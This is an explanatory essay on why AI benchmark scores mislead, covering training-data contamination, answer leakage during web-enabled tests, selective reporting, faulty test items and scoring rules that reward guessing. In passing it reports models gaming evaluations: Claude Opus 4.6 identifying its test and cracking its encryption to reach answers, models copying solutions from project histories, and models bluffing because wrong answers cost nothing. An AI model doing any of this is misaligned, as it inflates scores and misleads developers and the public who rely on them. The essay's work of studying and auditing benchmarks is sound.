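OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that its staff considered almost impossible. In `django__django-14725`, for example, the tests require a new parameter (a named option) called `edit_only`, but the issue does not mention that name, so a programmer could solve the problem well, call the option something else and fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning nonetheless mentioned that `edit_only` might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

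Recall helps most on items where the model would otherwise have to guess. If it would guess a name correctly only 2% of the time, remembering the name raises its expected mark on that item by up to 0.98. As with the GSM8K problems, a remembered answer adds little when the model would have solved the item anyway.

The 31 items are worth 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported that the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so recalling this many items could in principle account for a gain of that size. The true contribution was probably smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by a lucky guess or from clues in the code, and the earlier models may have recalled some of them too. The concern grows as models improve, because once they solve nearly all the fair items, a larger share of the remaining points depends on unfair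 ones.

Knowing about `edit_only` is useful to anyone who works with a recent version of Django, so model developers have good reason to train on the release notes. That knowledge is a problem for the benchmark because the item uses code from before the parameter existed.

### Disguising familiar code

Chen and colleagues also measured how much models depend on knowing a project's code. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing how the program behaved. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software translated each model's fix back into the original names before running the usual tests.

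| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

(Gemini attempted only the 300 items with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger drop is not directly comparable.)

For the three other models, the researchers also tested each change separately. Rewording the issues did not lower two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2 points, while renaming alone lowered all three by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The models had relied on names to navigate the code. On one Django item, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but submitted the same fix both times.

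The drop suggests that scores on famous projects overstate how well models would work on private code, which no model has seen. It is not a measure of memorised answers, because an experienced Django programmer would also be slower if someone renamed everything in Django.

As a check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 items that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. They take this as a sign that disguising a task doesn't in itself make it harder. But a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five items, which chance could easily hide. They also ran this check on only one model.

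### What developers find in their own training data

Developers can search the training data directly. The report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5, called a system card, describes three filters. They removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, or were marked with a canary string. Reworded questions from the AIME mathematics competition still got through, as did official solutions and answers written by models.

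On one AIME problem, the model gave the correct answer, 237, even though its written working ended with 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671. It had wrongly subtracted 1 a few steps earlier. Without that mistake, the fraction would have been 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. The written working could not have produced the right answer, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorized it.

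Having a benchmark's answers in the training data may not raise a model's score. CharXiv Reasoning asks about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its question-and-answer pairs in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers altered 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, as did models from Google and OpenAI. If memorised answers had contributed much to the original scores, the scores on the altered items should have been lower.

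For SWE-bench, Anthropic compared the models' patches with the reference solutions, using another Claude model to estimate how likely each patch was to have come from memory. The estimate ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped that item for all models. At its main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the items in each of three SWE-bench versions. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Without the suspicious items, Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and added that the model had also improved on internal tests that were not in any training data.

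This is among the few estimates of how many points memorisation contributes, and it suggests that most of the gain was real. But when Anthropic put the suspicious items back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Mythos Preview may therefore have memorised some hard items that the older models could not solve. The comparison also mainly detects copied code, so it could miss a model that has memorised only a name such as `edit_only` and writes the rest itself. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a coding benchmark and applies a similar check to it, acknowledges that a clean result does not rule out contamination.

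### Finding the answers during the test

A model with access to the web can also come across a benchmark's answers during the test. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, after a better check showed that a few answers had come from published benchmark material. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

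Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking in two of the 1,266 problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Anthropic did not consider this a security problem because it had not restricted the model's search.

Anthropic made a similar correction for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check again flagged 11 answers, but only 5 were right on the second attempt, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections cover only the cases that the check caught, and an earlier version of the check had missed some of them.

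Coding benchmarks have the same problem. In February, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro because its questioning method had found rarer and milder contamination in Pro. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis later dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation, but because of faults in the tasks, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

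### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Developers also decide which results the public sees. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. A reader comparing new models from two developers will often find few benchmarks that both reported.

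Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. They also described the same benchmark in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve marketing as much as science.

The percentages don't show that developers hid bad results. Some models handle images or sound and need their own tests, and developers had little time to adopt a benchmark published late in the year. The study also left out model cards and other technical documents, where developers may report more scores. Developers can also omit a score out of caution. Anthropic left out Mythos Preview's result on MMMU-Pro, a test with university-level questions about images, because it had found many of the images in the training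 data and could not tell how much they had helped.

Still, a developer can make its model look better than an equally good rival by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks of 500 items each. Each model will come out ahead on about ten by chance. If the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, as in the earlier example, the average lead on those ten will be about 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.1 points. Each developer could then publish a table of only the benchmarks its own model won.

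### Picking the best of several results

Developers can also choose which score to report from a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that testers make many choices that affect a score, such as how to word the prompt. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified without extended reasoning and 80.6% with it, and used the higher figure in its summary, with a footnote. For Opus 4.6, it used 80.8% in the summary, although a changed prompt had produced 81.4%. These differences are small, and readers can see them because Anthropic disclosed both results for each model.

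The effect can be larger when a developer privately tests many versions of a model. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Meta did this on a platform where people vote for the better of two answers, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed set of questions.

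Suppose a developer has k variants, all of which would average 80% over the pool from which the items came. On 500 items, chance moves each score by about σ = 1.8 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will exceed 80% by an average of

σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(k),

where e(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. As with the ImageNet classifiers, similar variants offer fewer separate chances of a lucky score, and if ρ is 1, picking the best gains nothing.

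| Variants tested | e(k) | Points gained, ρ = 0 | Points gained, ρ = 0.46 | Points gained, ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

If all 27 variants were equally good, publishing the highest score would overstate performance by 1 to 4 points. In practice some variants are better than others, and picking the highest score tends to select a better one, so part of the lead is real.

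The two higher correlations in the table come from Yang and Chen's study of five versions of one small Qwen model. When they pooled all the questions from GSM8K and MMLU, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But the leaderboard score they studied gives each benchmark equal weight. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, compared with MMLU's 14,042, so chance affects its score far more, and it accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the combined score. The versions were much less alike on GSM8K, and the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. A developer can therefore still have many chances of a lucky score even when the models agree on most questions.

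*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines the practice of testing several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that would correspond to winning roughly 64% of comparisons. In experiments on the real platform, submitting several variants could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

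Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be good evidence of a difference, even if its developer had tested only one model. The other three leads were large enough, but could stop being good evidence if the developer had privately tested several variants and submitted the best. For the third-ranked model, three variants would be enough. The leaderboard does not record how many variants developers test.

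## Audits of questions, answer keys and tests

A score can also mislead because the benchmark contains mistakes. The answer key may be wrong, the tests may require something the question never mentions, or they may check so little that a bad answer passes. Auditors go item by item, reading the question as a model would see it and comparing it with the grader and the reference solution. They often study failed attempts too, to see whether the answer or the grader was wrong. This is slow, so they usually start with the items that good models fail.

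Faulty items can push a score up or down. Suppose a model truly solves a share t of the items, and the grader rejects a share u of its correct answers and accepts a share v of its wrong ones. The score is then

t(1 − u) + (1 − t)v = v + t(1 − u − v).

If the tests reject u = 16% of correct answers and accept v = 10% of wrong ones, a weak model that solves 30% of the items scores 32.2%, slightly too high. A strong model that solves 95% scores 80.3%, almost 15 points too low. The real difference between them is 65 points, but their scores differ by only 48. Overly strict tests lower the scores of strong models most, because those models give more correct answers that can be rejected, while lenient tests mainly raise the scores of weak models.

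### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of leaked answers and the results of an audit. The audit covered 138 items that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every fault that any of them reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 items had serious faults.

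| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The item `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` has tests of the first kind. Pylint checks Python code, and part of it draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which programmers use to state what kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

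The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions that function. If a model fixes the diagrams with a function called something else, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the patch scores zero. Neither the filter that Jimenez and colleagues used for such names nor OpenAI's later screening removed this item.

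The item `sympy__sympy-18199` tests for features that nobody asked the model to add. It concerns a SymPy function that looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue reports that the function leaves out the solution x = 0 for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. This call looks for an x whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution.

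The human programmer's pull request fixed the missing zero along with two other issues, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the model is given only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all 418 other items and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. If the model with that score passed none of the faulty items, it solved about 97% of the fair ones, up from about 90% for the best model six months earlier. That would leave only 13 or 14 fair items unsolved, too few to show much further progress.

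This calculation assumes that no model passes a faulty item. OpenAI describes these items as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still pass some by guessing or remembering a name. If the model that scored 80.9% passed 31 faulty items, it solved only 89% of the fair ones, and the published score doesn't show whether this happened.

Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, well above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%. Even if the model solved every fair item, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized or guessed details that the issues left out. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than OpenAI's engineers thought. The 83.6% is therefore better read as the score a perfect programmer would get without luck or inside knowledge than as a limit on what models can score.

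### Two estimates of the fault rate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the items in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They found 85 items that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, reviewed 40 of them, and judged 14 to be faulty, a rate of 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark. Including items that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

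OpenAI used a broader selection, reviewing every item that a single model failed at least some of the time instead of a sample of them. But the choice of items explains only part of the disagreement. If OpenAI's 138 items had been faulty at Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, about 48 would have been faulty, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is still within the earlier range.

Chance in the choice of the 40 items also probably doesn't explain the difference, because a rate of 35% on 40 items has a standard error of 7.5 points and OpenAI's rate was 24 points higher. Most of the difference probably comes from how the items were reviewed. Six engineers notice more problems than two researchers do, especially if an objection from any one engineer leads to a second check.

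Brand and Denain judged items strictly, by their own account. They counted one item as faulty because its issue mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also checked negative minutes. Many programmers would have fixed both without being told, so another reviewer could reasonably have called the item fair.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and meant to be closer to real development work. Its makers also collected them automatically from the histories of software projects. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks.

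An automatic filter first checked each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its own software environment, where they could run the tests and read the surrounding code. This helped them decide whether a programmer could have worked out a missing detail. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. The audit classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.

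Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It blamed the way such benchmarks reuse tests from pull requests. Programmers write those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for every other way of solving the problem.

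If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are fair. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those were broken. It could have solved every fair task and passed 75 broken ones, or it could have passed all 219 broken tasks and solved only 368 fair ones. Its success rate on the fair tasks was therefore between 72% and 100%.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the progress over the eight months. The earlier model passed 23.3% of all tasks, so it solved at most a third of the fair ones, even if it passed no broken tasks. The later model solved at least 72% of the fair tasks. Broken tasks alone can't explain that improvement, though leaked solutions could have contributed.

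### Tests that accept too much

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little of what the task asks for. OpenAI's engineers thought such low-coverage tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Another 24.7% had faults that should make a good solution fail. A model that passed every other task would score 75.3%, five points below the actual best score. Even allowing for lenient tests, the best model therefore passed some tasks whose hidden requirements it should not have known.

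An independent auditor used Claude to help examine 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and found overly lenient tests more often than overly strict ones. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address anyway, so a patch that still required one could pass.

Another task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its "is not one of" operator should return true when a value is missing from a list. The original programmers mistakenly made it do the same as "is one of" and corrected it later, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. Those tests require the answer "false" for the number 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct patch fails and one that repeats the mistake passes.

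To avoid unfair tests, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, with details of the reference solution that a model could not guess. The independent auditor found that these lists often went far beyond what the tests check. A long list shows the model how the human programmer solved the problem, which leaves the model fewer decisions to make.

A random sample is better for finding lenient tests than a review that starts from failures, because every model may pass an item whose tests check almost nothing. But a review by one person with an AI assistant is less authoritative than one by five engineers per task. OpenAI's results suggest that lenient tests are easy to overlook. Its agents classified them as the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure.

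### FrontierMath and its answer key

Mathematics benchmarks can avoid many of these problems by asking for a single exact answer. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, originally had 350 problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research-level mathematics. The 50 hardest form a separate group, Tier 4. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer such as a large whole number or an exact formula, so that the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics was below 1%.

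Marking is automatic. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python programs before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns none.

Only 12 problems are public, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to some of the others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems OpenAI did not have and 25% of the 28 it did. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI's access had helped the model.

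Since lucky guesses are so rare, a mistake in the answer key nearly always takes a point from a good model and rarely gives a model a point it didn't earn. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI corrected the wording of one of the public problems in January 2026. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the original wording. Epoch AI also fixed the grader for one Tier 4 problem and gave the point to the models that had solved it. One problem was worth 2.1 percentage points on that tier.

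The known share of faulty problems grew with each closer look:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate for the original release | 7% |
| May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before the full human check | About a third |
| June 2026 | Completed audit | 42% |

The October 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which also reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced the AI-assisted review in May. The early checks may have missed so many errors because confirming an answer means solving the problem again, which can take a specialist hours or days.

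In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score rose, as would be expected if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The order of the models stayed much the same, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores, as with the new ImageNet images.

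The audit also changes the meaning of an earlier result. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems outside Tier 4. Allowing for an error rate of 10%, it estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems outside Tier 4. These may not be the same problems as the 125 unsolved ones, but if the errors were critical, many of the unsolved problems were probably impossible to get right as they stood.

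Scores on the corrected version soon approached the maximum. In June, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 and that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% at the start of the year. The audit changed or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections could account for at most about 38 points of the rise in Tier 4 scores, and better models must account for the rest.

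By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 remaining private problems in Tier 4, a score of 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). These solutions are also good evidence that the corrected answer key is right, since a model is very unlikely to arrive at the same long number as a wrong key.

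An exact answer still doesn't show how a model found it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The answer was correct and the rules allowed models to search the literature, but the problem needed less original mathematics than its author had intended.

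### Robot tests that need less skill than they seem to

A benchmark can mark every answer correctly and still be a poor test of the ability it is meant to measure. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in five simulated tests of robot arms. A typical task gives the robot camera images and an instruction such as "put one block on another". The most popular of the five, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026.

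The researchers first looked for shortcuts by building a small control program of about 90 million parameters that could not read. Each benchmark takes its instructions from a fixed public list, so the program received a number for each task instead of the words. If it scored as well as the best systems, a high score could not be evidence that a robot understands language or has learned from a wide range of experience.

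| Benchmark | Small program | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The small program nearly matched the record on three of LIBERO's four parts. It also beat OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion parameters, on all four, by 39 points on the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues chose the best of several saved versions of their program by testing them on the benchmark, which raises its scores a little, but not enough to explain leads of that size. On the fifth benchmark, CALVIN, the program matched some widely used systems but fell well short of the best. The top systems on LIBERO may have general skills, but these results show that LIBERO can't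 be used to tell whether they do.

The second check was whether a lead could be due to chance. Most papers publish only an average success rate, but the significance of a lead also depends on how often the two systems succeed on different trials. Suppose one system succeeds in 450 of 500 trials and another in 460, giving published averages of 90% and 92%. If the second succeeds wherever the first does and in ten more trials, the lead is very unlikely to be chance. But if the second succeeds in all 50 trials that the first failed and fails in 40 others, the lead could easily be chance.

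Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated how large a lead must be to be significant regardless of the individual trial results. Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% of those on SimplerEnv had a lead that large, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other claims may be correct, but they can't be confirmed without the results of each trial. Records on the newer benchmarks reach the threshold more easily partly because fewer groups have reported results on them and the gaps between records are wider.

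The third check was for narrow coverage. CALVIN's score is the average number of tasks a robot completes out of a chain of five. In training, the blocks on the table start in many positions, but the official test always uses the same positions. The researchers tested three systems with new starting positions drawn from the training range. The score of X-VLA, the newest system, fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the other two scores fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

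Drawing new chains of tasks while keeping the old block positions changed the scores by at most 0.11, so the systems had not become tuned to the test's particular chains. They did depend on its narrow range of layouts. In the formula for S − T, the gap between the score and the benchmark's own pool was small, and the gap between that pool and a wider range of tasks was large. The official positions may also happen to be easy, and three systems are too few to fully separate this explanation from dependence on the layouts.

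Lastly, Jiang and colleagues examined training data. SimplerEnv tests systems in simulation, but they are usually trained on recordings of real robots, so readers take a high score as a sign that a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions. However, the rules do not restrict the source of training data. X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad training, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. The researchers trained a separate network of only 22 million parameters for each task on 120 demonstrations, which they recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the test's. Together, these networks succeeded in 91 trials. Readers can't tell from the score which approach a developer used, so the researchers suggest that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how close it is to the test.

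### What auditors miss

Auditors have to decide how much a competent solver should be able to guess, and they disagree. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers and agents had the same tasks and the same list of faults, but the engineers' judgements matched the agents' fault categories in only 74% of cases. The share of tasks counted as broken can be 27% or 34% depending on who judges them, so an exact ceiling calculated from either figure would be misleading.

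Auditing only failed items also makes the corrections one-sided. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 items, but the tests wrongly rejected 40 of its answers and wrongly accepted another 40. The errors cancel out, so 80% is the right score. Auditors who find only the 40 wrong rejections will raise the score to 88%, which is 8 points too high.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the 362 items that o3 solved consistently. Those items are clearly possible to pass, but the auditors did not check whether the passing patches were correct. Brand and Denain point to evidence that some were not. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, and when other researchers ran each project's full set of tests, they found that some passing patches had broken other parts of the program. Stricter tests would catch more of these patches, but Brand and Denain warn that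 tests written around the reference solution can reject every other correct solution.

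## Scoring rules and rubrics: what counts as a good answer

A benchmark's makers must decide how many points each kind of answer earns. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A developer who chooses models by such a score will tend to choose ones that guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to help explain hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a base model that fits its training text well must have an error rate on such facts at least roughly equal to the share that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about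 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't solved the problem because developers judge the results by benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Under the usual scoring rule, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 false birthdays, while a model that always said "I don't know" would earn no points.

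Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L.

"I don't know" still earns zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L). If the makers want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, they need L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% needs 9.

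The makers could instead give t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Answering would earn p on average and abstaining would earn t, so the best choice would be the same.

Some school and university entrance exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers, and candidates know the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same by stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. They want this change in the best-known benchmarks because a separate test for hallucinations has little influence if most of the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing.

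### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

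OpenAI's announcement compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
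| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a useless model that always declined to answer would beat them. Under either rule, the separate percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers are more informative than a single total.

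The comparison doesn't prove that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers with as few wrong ones as possible, and the benchmark's grading has a separate category for questions a model does not attempt. Accuracy was never meant to be the only measure, but developers have often used it as the headline result.

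### Telling the model the rule

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model knows how its answers will be marked. They call a question with a stated scoring rule an open rubric. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's score rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%.

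GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions before the instruction and 98.5% after it. By these figures, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Leaving those questions unanswered had therefore been sensible for most purposes, but it had kept the model out of first place.

The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average scores per question without and with this check.

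| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they used the penalty. This doesn't depend on the models knowing about the penalty, since the check also helped all four models when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling them. Stating the rule lets a cautious model guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. When the models were told there was no penalty, the check also seemed to raise accuracy slightly, but in that case the researchers had changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

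Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though they were given the rule. They were overconfident in their answers, and a penalty alone can't correct that.

### Objections to penalties

Users seldom tell a model how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use in this respect, because the model has to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still bluff when no penalty is stated.

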